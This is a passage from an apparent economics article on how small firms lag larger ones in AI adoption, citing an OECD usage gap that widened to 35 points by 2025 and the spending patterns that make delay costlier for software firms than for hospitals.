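Small firms have fewer of these options, and they are already behind in AI use. According to the OECD, the gap in AI use between companies with at least 250 employees and those with fewer than 50 widened from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. This doesn't show that small firms are losing customers as a result. Many aren't waiting by choice, since the OECD reports that they lack finance, skills and digital infrastructure, among other things. But AI tends to be worth more to companies that can spread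 its cost over more sales, so a small firm that starts late may face a larger rival whose costs have already fallen.

How much a firm loses by waiting probably also depends on how central AI is to its work. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify in October. A software company that kept AI away from its programmers for a year would give up the use businesses spend the most on. A hospital that postponed automated diagnosis for a year could still use AI for most of its paperwork.
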